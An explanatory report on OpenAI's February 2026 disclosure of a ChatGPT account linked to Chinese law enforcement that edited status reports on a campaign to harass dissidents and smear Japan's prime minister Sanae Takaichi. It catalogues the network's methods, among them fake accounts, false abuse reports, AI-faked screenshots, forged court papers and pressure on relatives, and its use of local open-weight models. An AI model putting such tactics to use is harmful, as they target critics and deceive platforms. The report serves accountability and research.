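# ChatGPT's limited role in the Chinese network that intimidated dissidents, exposed in February 2026

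## What did OpenAI disclose in February 2026?

In February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, reported that it had banned one ChatGPT account, which it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. That person had used ChatGPT mostly to edit internal status reports for superiors. The reports described a covert campaign to silence dissidents and foreign critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. ChatGPT seems to have had little part in the campaign itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) states that the online content its investigators found did not appear to come from the company's models. The status reports also mentioned other AI models, which the operators ran on their own computers.

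The user called this work "cyber special operations". Lyngaas wrote in CNN's *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the user treated ChatGPT like a diary. Several news outlets called the user an official, but OpenAI does not give the person's name, rank or agency, and its phrase "associated with" could cover a contractor as well as a serving officer. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* pointed out that there is evidence of only one account.

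### Influence operations and transnational repression

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway or silence an audience. In a covert one, the operators hide who they are. OpenAI uses a narrower definition in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), where covert influence operations are "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal their identity or intentions. This definition fits propaganda well, but it fits less well with much of what the ChatGPT user described, which was meant to make particular people stop speaking. For example, the user said operators filed false complaints to try to get dissidents' social media accounts removed.

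When Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator at OpenAI, briefed reporters before publication, he called the case transnational repression, which means a government harassing, threatening or coercing its critics abroad. "It's not just digital, it's not just about trolling, it's industrialized," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. A campaign can involve both propaganda and transnational repression, but their success has to be measured differently, because a propaganda post fails if nobody reads it, while a threat needs to reach only one person.

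### Two kinds of AI tool

ChatGPT is a frontier chatbot, meaning it uses one of the most capable AI models of its time and runs on OpenAI's own servers. Because every request passes through those servers, the company can examine what a user has typed and close the account. It can also train the model to refuse some requests.

The maker of an open-weight model gives up most of that control. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. The maker may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but it does not see the prompts and has no account to close. DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, appear in the status reports that OpenAI examined.

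These alternatives matter when judging how much ChatGPT helped. Uplift is what an operation can do with a tool beyond what it could do with the next best one available. ChatGPT might turn a clumsy monthly report into a smooth one and save its author an hour. But if a model downloaded to an office computer would have done the job about as well, the uplift is close to zero, however often the author used ChatGPT.

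The effort needed to use ChatGPT from China is a small hint that this user saw some advantage in it. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong. Neither is on its list of *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, where OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend the accounts of people who connect from unlisted places. Users in China get around the restriction with a VPN, which routes their internet traffic through another country so that they appear to be there. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), OpenAI reported that two other groups of users, likely from China, had connected through VPNs. It has not explained how the law-enforcement user connected, but a VPN is the likely route for anyone in China.

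The user probably went to some trouble to have an American chatbot edit the reports, which say that colleagues were using Chinese models at the time. ChatGPT may have written better, or the user may have preferred it or had no local model available. OpenAI doesn't explain this user's choice, and it wrote that it could not determine why the two later groups had chosen American AI over Chinese models.

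### The timeline, and what is missing from it

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's investigators also searched the open internet for traces of what the user had described. On 28 November, they noted the view counts on a YouTube channel that had posted videos against Takaichi. On 29 November, they confirmed that X had restricted the account of one dissident whom the user claimed to have targeted. On 30 November, they confirmed that this account and two other targeted accounts were still active.

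OpenAI's announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), is dated 25 February 2026. The Chinese case is the last and longest of the seven case studies released that day. The others cover two scams run from Cambodia, a set of likely Chinese accounts that drafted emails to US officials and analysts, and three influence operations with likely Russian operators or Russian-speaking users. The November checks were nearly three months old by then, so they describe the network's visible traces as of late autumn.

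OpenAI does not say how it found the account or when it banned the user. Lyngaas adds only that the ban came after the company discovered the activity. The user was still sending requests at the end of October, so the ban must have come in the nearly four months between then and publication. About two weeks after ChatGPT declined to help plan the operation, the same user could still ask it to edit a report on the operation's progress.

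OpenAI did not disclose how it found the Chinese account. In another case study in the same publication, about a likely Russian user who wrote articles about African politics, OpenAI states that its investigation followed a lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook. An outside tip, an automatic alert, or an analyst following up on an older case could have led OpenAI to the Chinese account. Companies have reasons to keep detection methods from the people they are trying to detect, but without that information, readers can infer little from one success about how likely OpenAI is to catch the next account of this kind.

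### Spamouflage and the 2023 charges

Much of what the user described was familiar by 2026. Researchers had for years followed a pro-Beijing network of fake accounts, which they named Spamouflage. According to The Record's *Chinese law enforcement linked to largest covert influence operation ever discovered*, they had tracked its separate clusters since 2019. In August 2023, Meta removed thousands of accounts and Pages and said it could for the first time connect the activity to a single operation. Rosen (2023), in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, reported that the operation had targeted more than 50 apps, including Facebook, X, YouTube, Pinterest and LiveJournal, and linked it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement".

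Despite its size, Spamouflage had not attracted much of an audience. The Record described its posts as generally of very low quality and wrote that they often failed to reach their intended audiences in Taiwan, the United States, Australia, Britain and Japan. Nimmo, who then led global threat intelligence at Meta, called it the largest covert influence operation known at the time, "though unsuccessful" (DW, *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China*).

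A website connects the banned ChatGPT account to this older network. The user described a site that operators had built to publish personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and OpenAI recognised it as one it had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024, which is a fairly specific match. But OpenAI's attribution to Chinese law enforcement is weaker support for Meta's than an unconnected team's would be, because Nimmo spoke for both companies' investigations and both companies used almost the same phrase for the people responsible.

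US prosecutors have provided more independent evidence. In April 2023 they unsealed a criminal complaint in a federal court in Brooklyn against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. JURIST's *DOJ arrests China nationals for targeting pro-democracy activists and dissidents in US* (2023) covered the charges and the arrest of two people whom prosecutors accused of running an unofficial Chinese police station in New York. Some accounts give the number of officers charged as 40 because they include a second complaint, unsealed the same day, about efforts to remove dissidents from an American telecommunications company's platform. Together, the complaints named 44 defendants, 40 of them police officers, according to a Justice Department release that Lawfare reprinted.

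The 34 officers, prosecutors alleged, belonged or had belonged to a task force with the name "912 Special Project Working Group", which worked from a ministry building in Beijing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* sets out the allegations:

- Members created thousands of fake online personas, some of them posing as Americans, to harass critics and spread official propaganda on themes that ministry headquarters chose.
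- Under a standing order from headquarters, they used these accounts to make death threats against one well-known critic and to demand that US authorities arrest that person.
- They broke into dissidents' video meetings. In a meeting to commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre they posted threats in the chat, and in another they drowned out the speakers with loud music and screams.
- New members received a written guide to opening fake accounts with temporary email addresses and to posting without appearing to flood a platform.

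The Justice Department also alleged that the group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without detection. If other police units work in a similar way, someone has to write up the results, which is what the user in the 2025 case turned to ChatGPT for. The writers of such reports would also have a reason to make the results look good.

The charges are allegations, and US law presumes the defendants innocent. They were at large, and prosecutors believed that all of them lived in China. The charges also don't identify the ChatGPT user's employer. The task force in the complaint worked in Beijing, while the user wrote about a team in a province and similar teams in others. The complaint does support the broader claim that Chinese police officers ran organised harassment of critics abroad, with many of the same methods, more than two years before the user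 asked for help with the Takaichi plan. OpenAI itself drew the comparison, citing fake accounts used against critics, disrupted livestreams and attempts to recruit sympathetic influencers.

### China's response

The Chinese government rejected the account. At a foreign ministry briefing on Thursday 26 February, the day after publication, spokeswoman Mao Ning said "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned" and added that she did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Savov's Bloomberg report, *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. On Friday she dismissed the allegations as completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' paraphrase of her answer in *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026).

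As the two agencies reported her answers, Mao did not dispute any particular date, document or social media account, so outsiders have no specific claim to check against OpenAI's evidence. Both exchanges are also missing from the official English transcripts on the website of China's consulate in Cebu (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* and its counterpart for February 27).

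## What did the Chinese network do, and with which tools?

The fullest description of the network comes from its own status reports, which the user pasted into ChatGPT for editing. OpenAI matched some of their contents to posts and accounts on the open internet. The user is the only source for the rest, which OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove because social media companies hold the evidence or the events happened offline.

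### Staff, accounts and posts

In one report, the user claimed that 300 operators in their province worked on influence operations. Other updates mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI doesn't say how many of mainland China's 31 provincial-level divisions have a team or how large the other teams are, so the figure of 300 can't be scaled up to a national total. OpenAI estimates at least hundreds of operators nationwide, but doesn't say who employed them. They could be police officers, civilian police staff, contractors or a mixture.

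The user's other figures are larger and harder to check:

- Operators worked on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, and on over 300 foreign platforms.
- They made millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones.
- They used thousands of accounts, many of them fake or under the operation's direction.
- They had a repertoire of over 100 tactics, which the user sorted under themes such as manipulating narratives, attacking critics' legitimacy, applying psychological pressure and exploiting platforms.

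If these numbers are right, posts on Chinese platforms outnumbered those on foreign platforms by well over ten to one. Most of the output was therefore meant for readers in China, although news coverage focused on the dissidents abroad and the Japanese prime minister.

In one update, the user wrote that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. The number of platforms is less impressive than it sounds, because the average is roughly 250 posts on each, and some of the traces OpenAI found were on sites where few people go for politics, such as Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site, and Behance, where designers show their portfolios.

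Bureaucratic habits may also have helped inflate the figure of 100 tactics. OpenAI elsewhere writes of "dozens", and several of its examples are similar to each other, such as trolling a dissident's posts and flooding critical conversations with irrelevant material. Some tactics were only ideas, including infiltrating Western platforms, which the user discussed as a possibility.

Nimmo described the operations to reporters as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios. "Resource intensive" is fair if the staffing claim is roughly right, since 300 salaries in a single province would require a large budget. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter that accompanied the disclosure, calls the overall effort a "maturing bureaucratized system", which is consistent with the monthly reports that are the network's best-documented product.

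### Choosing and profiling targets

The user said the teams' tasks included analysing and profiling targets, and mentioned AI tools for monitoring and profiling. OpenAI doesn't explain how the teams chose targets or what the profiles contained.

Most of the people and groups it named have an audience that Chinese censors can't cut off. They include Li Ying, the dissident behind the X account "Teacher Li is not your teacher", the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, and Wang Dan, a leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Chinese security forces had targeted Li and Safeguard Defenders before.

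*Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg's (2026) study of the Chinese companies that sell monitoring and manipulation of online opinion, helps explain why a provincial team would spend its time on people in other countries. In 2016 a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbreaks of public criticism. Police departments, like courts, hospitals and tax offices, began to buy services that track what people say about them online. Such criticism can also start abroad, and Ohlberg found that even authorities in minor cities with little international exposure increasingly want suppliers who can watch Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts.

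### Making and spreading content

According to the user, AI helped create and translate content. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the material staff wrote themselves. Operators then posted and amplified the material through fake accounts, and the teams also worked with online influencers. The user claimed that operators had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support in the Takaichi campaign. Operators also built websites and forums outside China, including the site with dissidents' personal information that OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage.

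Wang Dan had already faced an accusation of sexual abuse, and the user claimed that operators built on it by inventing stories that tied him and two other dissidents to the scandal. When OpenAI searched for the three names together, it found posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, Behance and other platforms. The posts always named the same trio, often in homophobic and pornographic language. Unconnected authors would be unlikely to keep choosing the same three people, so the posts match the user's account well, though this doesn't identify who wrote them.

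The smear posts seem to have started around mid-2023, more than a year before Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Operators could have used earlier AI models, but the campaign didn't require them. The fake obituary of another dissident, which the user also attributed to the network, dates from the same summer.

Operators seem to have moved accounts from one target to another. In January 2025, an X account made nine replies to a post in which Li Ying quoted a study by Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted both and accused them of spying. The account then posted nothing for ten months. On 19 November, it posted five tweets with the hashtag of the campaign against Takaichi. A private person who disliked all three targets would probably have posted something in between.

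The user claimed that teams had opened accounts on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, in the names of leading dissidents to pre-empt their possible use of the platform. Copying a name and profile picture takes minutes and doesn't require AI. OpenAI found five accounts that appeared to impersonate the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024, which suggests a single organiser. It also found smaller batches in the names of Li Ying and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School.

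Software can organise this kind of work without writing any of the posts. Ohlberg describes several Chinese products for managing online commenters, mostly on domestic platforms. One, called "Army Dog" in English, lets administrators assign tasks, hand out talking points, coordinate when and where comments appear, and track the results. Another company's system mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. There is no evidence that the user's teams had either product, but such tools show how a manager could direct 300 people across hundreds of sites and get the kind of figures used in status reports.

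### Turning platforms' rules against critics

Social media companies rely on users to report abuse and partly automate their response, which the network tried to exploit. The user described several ways to trigger automatic enforcement against dissidents' accounts, mostly by reporting made-up violations. In Hui Bo's case, the operators claimed to have provoked him into arguments and then reported his replies.

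The user gave more detail about a campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X. They claimed the campaign used over 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments, send terrorist images by direct message and file false reports. The comments were public, but only X and the target could confirm the direct messages, and only X could confirm the reports.

The user once suggested that some false reports came with AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. OpenAI doesn't say which model made them. A convincing fake screenshot might sway a human moderator who would ignore a complaint without evidence, so this is one of the few cases described where AI may have added something that extra staff could not easily supply. An ordinary image editor can also fake a screenshot, though more slowly.

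The most ambitious attempt used forged legal documents. The user quoted a Chinese security official as saying that operators had forged papers from a US county court and submitted them to a social media platform, hoping it would take content down. The official added that the operators had not completed the attempt, but that it showed potential. OpenAI does not name the court or the platform. The admission that the attempt was incomplete makes the story a little more believable, because someone inventing successes would have had no reason to include it.

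### Pressure offline

The user repeatedly stressed the value of combining online and offline work. Inside China, the offline work used ordinary police powers. One update described police arresting and interrogating a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Another described how officers might falsely accuse a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters in the suspect's home town.

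In a third case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. They photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if local people had made them.

Pressure on relatives is also the tactic with the strongest evidence from outside OpenAI. Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, answered questions from Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board about China's monitoring of people in Canada. Their submission, *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, treats threats against family members in China as a specific feature of the government's overseas monitoring. It doesn't verify the poster story but makes it unsurprising.

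Chinese officers have no legal powers abroad, but the user claimed that Chinese operators once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. The user did not name the dissident, who apparently lived in the United States. OpenAI gives no date or place and doesn't say whether the warning came in person, by phone or online, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Such a warning could frighten a dissident without secure immigration status, even if it came only once and from a stranger.

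Nimmo told reporters that the network was trying to hit the party's critics with "everything, everywhere, all at once", according to a CNN report quoted by Taiwan News. Police forces and propagandists had most of these methods before language models existed.

### The local AI models

The user's updates referred to AI for five kinds of work: monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal documentation. Most of this seems to have involved open-weight models on the operators' own computers, especially Chinese ones. One monthly report included a claim that teams in the user's province had tried out three models:

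- **DeepSeek-R1** is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The full version needs a server with several powerful chips, but DeepSeek also published smaller versions that run on a good desktop computer.
- **Qwen2.5** is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes from very small to fairly large. Like R1, it can translate, summarise, classify and draft text.
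- **YOLOv8** recognises objects in images and video, and cannot write anything. It comes from Ultralytics, which is not a Chinese company.

OpenAI doesn't say which model did which task. The two language models could have handled translation, drafting and the sorting of posts. The network may have used YOLOv8 for monitoring, for example to pick out pictures that contain banners or flags, but this is a guess based on what the software can do.

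Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN that OpenAI's findings "clearly" demonstrate that China is using AI tools to enhance its information operations, according to Taiwan News. "Clearly" is too strong for the local models, because OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had tried them. OpenAI's wording for the claim, "experimented with", can also mean anything from a brief trial to daily use.

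In February 2025, another branch of government, the data management bureau of Ordos in Inner Mongolia, installed DeepSeek-R1 to run locally on a government network. The model sends nothing to the internet, according to China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025). Staff can use it to converse, filter queries and correct errors in documents. So at least one Chinese local government had a private tool for correcting documents about eight months before the ChatGPT user sent a report on the Takaichi operation to an American company for polishing.

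OpenAI had seen a similar division of labour a year before the February 2026 disclosure. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of banned accounts, likely from China, whose users worked on a tool for monitoring social media. According to their sales material, the tool would read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, pick out calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and pass the results to Chinese authorities. The users used ChatGPT to write promotional text and debug code. But the model that appeared most often in the code was Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, in a version small enough for a desktop computer. The user who debugged the code also referred to Qwen and DeepSeek.

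OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used that code. Still, the code is stronger evidence than a line in a monthly report, because somebody wrote it and wanted it to work. The choice of Llama also shows that Chinese operators don't depend on Chinese models if they can download a foreign one.

OpenAI reported more such cases in October 2025. The users behind one group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for malware and phishing, and asked it to research what they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) covers people apparently linked to Chinese government bodies who used ChatGPT for surveillance planning, profiling and research on critics. All of these cases come from OpenAI and include only those users of local models who also had a ChatGPT account.

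### Other evidence of police use

Chinese police spending on digital surveillance is well documented. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports on a study by C4ADS, an American research organisation, which drew on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records. The study covers surveillance by the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. There is much less evidence that police use particular language models.

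The most direct source, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), identifies dozens of procurement documents over six months explicitly requesting tools built on DeepSeek models. But the buyer was the army, and Cheung and Lau acknowledge that dozens is a small number because the army's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw the study before publication and could not verify all the tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

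Cheung and Lau base their account of police use mainly on Chinese journal articles about using DeepSeek to analyse surveillance video, combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the spot. Most of these applications were still pilots. They add that police mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents and for other basic tasks, which would closely match the ChatGPT user's habits, but their source for this is a 2024 book. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so the book can't show how police use it.

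Police academics have taken an interest in AI tools. In *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work*, Lin (2025), of the People's Public Security University of China in Beijing, presents DeepSeek as a remedy for slow responses and inefficient service in police work. In *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web*, Zhang (2026) reports that researchers with links to law enforcement built AI tools to classify sensitive and illegal material from hidden websites. Papers like these show that Chinese police institutions have people who can set up and adapt AI models. They are weaker evidence of what an ordinary provincial unit does, since academics often write about fashionable tools before they are in use.

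Local governments in general adopted DeepSeek quickly, so a police unit that wanted to use it would have had many examples to follow. The Jamestown Foundation, the American think tank that also published Cheung and Lau's study, reported that public bodies and companies began adopting DeepSeek's R1 model soon after its release. One large port reported using it within three weeks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a list of more than 100 proposed uses of AI from the city of Xiamen, a few of which specifically recommend DeepSeek. Most of the proposals are harmless, such as catching errors in paperwork, but several from district governments concern surveillance. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, concludes from procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements that the Communist Party is using language models to automate censorship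 and enhance surveillance.

These sources make the user's claim about DeepSeek and Qwen quite believable. The models were free, Chinese and already common in government offices, and police researchers were writing about DeepSeek. But Cheung and Lau cite no police contract for DeepSeek, and none of this evidence concerns the user's province, which OpenAI has not named.

### GoLaxy and the commercial suppliers

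A leak from a private company gives a closer view of how AI could fit into covert influence work. In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published 399 pages of what appear to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research institution. *The GoLaxy Documents* presents the archive as evidence that the company harvests data, builds precise profiles and spreads propaganda with AI.

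The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how GoLaxy collects millions of data points from social media, builds psychological profiles from them, and uses DeepSeek to run fake personas tailored to each target. Benson said that these personas could adapt as a conversation developed, unlike older fake accounts that repeated the same slogans. The files also contained dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

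GoLaxy has strong links to the state, though the evidence for them comes partly from its own claims. The documents mention ties to military and civilian intelligence, and the researchers told Defense One (2025) that the company had run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. The two researchers also wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that nobody has publicly confirmed formal government control. GoLaxy denied everything when *The New York Times* asked for comment. Goldstein said he meanwhile watched pages disappear from its website, including a section on its government relationships.

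The files are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build than of what it had running. The Record calls the system "already operational", but Ohlberg, who worked from the same documents, writes that GoLaxy seems to have struggled to create fake personas on platforms such as Facebook and that it was short of money. Other researchers found that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. Ohlberg's account is more convincing because a company is more likely to exaggerate its abilities to a client than to invent difficulties in its internal documents.

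Western platforms' detection systems caused part of the trouble. To avoid them, GoLaxy gave up bulk automation and tried to make each persona behave like a person, posting from a single device with a stable internet address and keeping to one time zone. This makes the accounts harder to spot, but each one needs careful upkeep, even though a language model can write its posts with little effort. The ChatGPT user's network seems instead to have used large numbers of low-effort accounts, which the platforms often removed.

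No published evidence connects GoLaxy with that network, but the leak shows that a company with state clients was using DeepSeek for the kinds of tasks the user described, including profiling and content creation. Ohlberg found that other companies in the industry are also building DeepSeek-R1 into their products, and police departments are among the industry's regular customers. A provincial team could therefore have got its AI from a supplier without installing a model itself.

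Such models probably help these operations most with translation. Ohlberg points out that Chinese companies can find plenty of people to write comments for domestic platforms, but few who know foreign languages well enough to do it abroad. A model that writes passable Japanese or English partly makes up for that shortage. But she found that most of the commercial systems still depended on human operators in 2026, and fully autonomous ones seemed to be largely in testing.

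Profiling needs more computing power, and another leak suggests that a shortage of it limited at least one company, Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the system China uses to censor and monitor the internet. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on minutes and progress reports from the company's research teams. The teams were exploring how language models could combine location histories, social ties and browsing into profiles of people they deemed "harmful", and predict what those people would do next. In 2024 the researchers cited "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that run AI models, and shifted towards simpler databases of known facts and connections.

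Benson and Goldstein use the episode to argue for stricter American export controls on chips, but they concede that the predictions may be less accurate than the designers hope. Their newest documents date from before DeepSeek-R1. Cheung and Lau cite Chinese military researchers who credit DeepSeek with reducing the computing power needed for advanced reasoning, so the shortage may have eased by the time the ChatGPT user wrote about the province's experiments.

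## What did ChatGPT do for its user, and what did it refuse?

According to OpenAI, the person it banned used ChatGPT mainly to edit status reports. They also asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which ChatGPT refused to give. The headline of Savov's Bloomberg article mentions only the refusal, which makes the chatbot look like more of an obstacle than it was. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, ChatGPT refused this user once and otherwise did what they asked.

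### Editing the status reports

OpenAI has not published the reports or said how many the user sent, when the first one arrived or what ChatGPT changed in them. It calls them "periodic", and at least one was a monthly report. OpenAI writes that the user wanted help drafting the report that claimed 300 operators in the user's province, so ChatGPT may have turned notes into sentences as well as correcting finished text. The information about the operations must have come from the user, because ChatGPT had no other way to get it.

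This help can't have saved the network much work. If the province's 300 operators each worked 20 days a month, they worked 6,000 days in total. If ChatGPT saved the author a full day on each monthly report, that would be less than 0.02% of the total, and even ten such reports a month would bring it to less than 0.2%.

The better prose may have been more useful than the time saved. Senior officers can't read tens of thousands of posts, so they probably judge a unit largely by its reports, and a clear, confident report might help the unit keep its staff and budget. These benefits go to the author and the unit, but they don't make a post more convincing to a reader in Japan. A report that makes weak results sound good could also lead superiors to keep paying for methods that don't work. Nobody outside the network knows how its superiors received the reports.

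No known post depended on the editing, since the reports mostly described what operators had already done. The network gained little from the editing, but gave an American company the names of targets, staffing figures, a list of tactics and a hashtag that investigators could search for. The network would almost certainly have been better off if the user had written the reports without ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a separate group of accounts, likely from China, that also used ChatGPT to edit work reports.

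### The plan against Takaichi

In early October 2025 Takaichi was the new president of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party and was about to become prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China with a large Mongolian minority. OpenAI presents the plan as a response to this criticism.

Takaichi already had ties to activists for Inner Mongolia, which they call Southern Mongolia. SMHRIC (2025), a New York group that campaigns for the rights of Mongolians in China, identifies her as president of an alliance of Japanese members of parliament that supports Southern Mongolia. The group's article reports on a conference held in Japan's parliament building on 1 October to mark the centenary of the Inner Mongolian People's Party. The organisers chose that date, China's National Day, to send Beijing a message. Takaichi might have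 made the remarks that provoked the plan at this conference, but OpenAI doesn't say where she made them.

The user gave ChatGPT six main elements of a campaign and asked for help turning them into a plan. The table compares these elements with the status report the user returned with at the end of October, and with what investigators found online.

| Element of the plan | A topic in the later report? | Traces online |
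|---|---|---|
| Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi | Yes | Hostile posts on several platforms |
| Criticise her stance on immigrants, and send Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents | Yes | Posts about immigration; no public trace of emails |
| Use fake accounts and local internet users to create pressure over the cost of living | Yes | Posts about economic strain |
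| Accuse her of far-right leanings | Yes | A hashtag and memes |
| Stir up anger over US tariffs, to distract from relations with China | Yes | Memes about Japanese agriculture |
| Spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia | No | None described |

ChatGPT refused to give advice on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests for a time. About two weeks after the refusal, they asked ChatGPT to polish the report, which broadly followed the plan's structure. OpenAI calls it "clearly the same campaign". The overlap supports this, because the same user returned with five of the plan's six topics and an account of how operators had put them into practice. The topics alone would be weaker evidence, since any critic of Takaichi might have brought up immigration or her links to the far right.

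The match is weaker for methods than for topics. OpenAI lists the report's main subject areas and some operational details, such as the approach to Japanese influencers, but doesn't say whether the fake emails appeared in the report. The operators may have dropped the idea or sent emails that only the recipients saw.

It is also uncertain whether ChatGPT polished this report. OpenAI writes that the user "used ChatGPT to edit" status reports in general, but for this one it mentions only the request. ChatGPT probably complied, since OpenAI describes no second refusal.

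OpenAI does not explain why Inner Mongolia disappeared from the list of topics. The five remaining topics could all pass for complaints by Japanese people about their own politician, whereas praise for living conditions in a Chinese region would have hinted at who was behind the accounts. It would also have reminded readers of the criticism that Beijing disliked. A simpler possibility is that operators had not yet posted anything on the subject. Either way, the campaign described in the report no longer addressed the remarks that had prompted it.

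### The campaign in public

According to the status report, operators had launched a set of hashtags, including a Japanese phrase that OpenAI translates as "right-wing symbiont". A symbiont is an organism that lives in close association with another, so the phrase implies that Takaichi lives off the far right, or together with it. The insult was useful to investigators because few unconnected people would choose it independently, whereas many might call a politician an extremist.

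Investigators found a small number of posts with the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Google's blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. It appeared alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the damage American tariffs were doing to Japanese farmers. According to OpenAI's newsletter, the posts were also meant to inflame debates about immigration and economic strain, but the case study shows examples only of the far-right and tariff themes, along with later posts about Taiwan.

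Some of the work was careless. A Blogspot account registered in October posted a meme that accused Takaichi of secretly meeting the representative of Issuikai, a Japanese nationalist group, using a picture of him into which she had been edited. The same account posted another meme with a Japanese caption about Australia seizing an opportunity, under a Chinese title about American beef taking half of Japan's market. Few Japanese voters would read the title easily, and it suggested that the author spoke Chinese.

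The clearest sign of AI in the campaign comes from Pixiv, where one account made all its posts on 27 October and the site listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. OpenAI found no sign that its own models had made them. If the label is right, the operators also had an image generator, since the three models in the user's monthly report don't make pictures.

A YouTube channel created on the same day, 27 October, shows how the operators revised their wording. It posted the same video of Takaichi three times:

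- On 27 October, the title was in English and used the phrase "Right-wing Symbiotes".
- On 6 November, the title contained the Japanese hashtag from the status report.
- On 18 November, it contained a new version of the hashtag, with the same meaning but a more idiomatic Japanese construction.

Other accounts used the new version of the hashtag in November with the same memes as before. OpenAI concludes from the YouTube channel that the same operators had updated it. This is more likely than imitation, because an unconnected critic would have had to pick up an obscure phrase, correct its grammar and add it to a channel that already used the old one. On 19 November, a day after the new version appeared on YouTube, the X account that had earlier insulted Li Ying and Safeguard Defenders was still posting the original.

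In November, Takaichi suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan, and some of the accounts began to criticise her for it in English. One tweet with the original hashtag called her one of the most dangerous women in the world and accused her of threatening war. These posts differed greatly from the October plan, which was about Japanese domestic complaints, and English was better suited to readers outside Japan. OpenAI found no sign that ChatGPT had written them.

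The accounts' creation dates clustered around late October, after the refusal and shortly before the user asked for help with the report. OpenAI also noticed that the campaign's use of Blogspot and Pixiv resembled Spamouflage activity that Meta had described in 2023. The resemblance is modest evidence, because anyone can open accounts on both sites. The dates and the rare hashtag are stronger evidence of who ran the campaign.

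The platforms seem to have caught much of the campaign early. According to the user's assessment, they took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. Neither the platforms nor OpenAI has confirmed this number, but someone who wants to impress superiors has little reason to invent such a loss, except to excuse poor results. The removals also mean that investigators searching in November saw only part of what the operators had posted.

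### What OpenAI's rules forbid

Customers who use ChatGPT agree to follow OpenAI's usage policies. A new version took effect on 29 October 2025, around the time the user came back with the Takaichi report, while the request for a plan fell under the version from January. The changelog describes the October revision as a move to one set of rules for all of the company's products. Several bans in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) fit what the user described:

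- **Harassment:** customers may not use the services for threats, intimidation, harassment or defamation. The smear stories about Wang Dan and the terrorist images sent to a pro-Taiwan account are plain examples.
- **Deception:** the policies ban manipulating or deceiving people, including through spam and impersonation. The fake foreign residents in the Takaichi plan fall under this.
- **Human rights:** customers may not use the services to interfere with other people's exercise of their rights.
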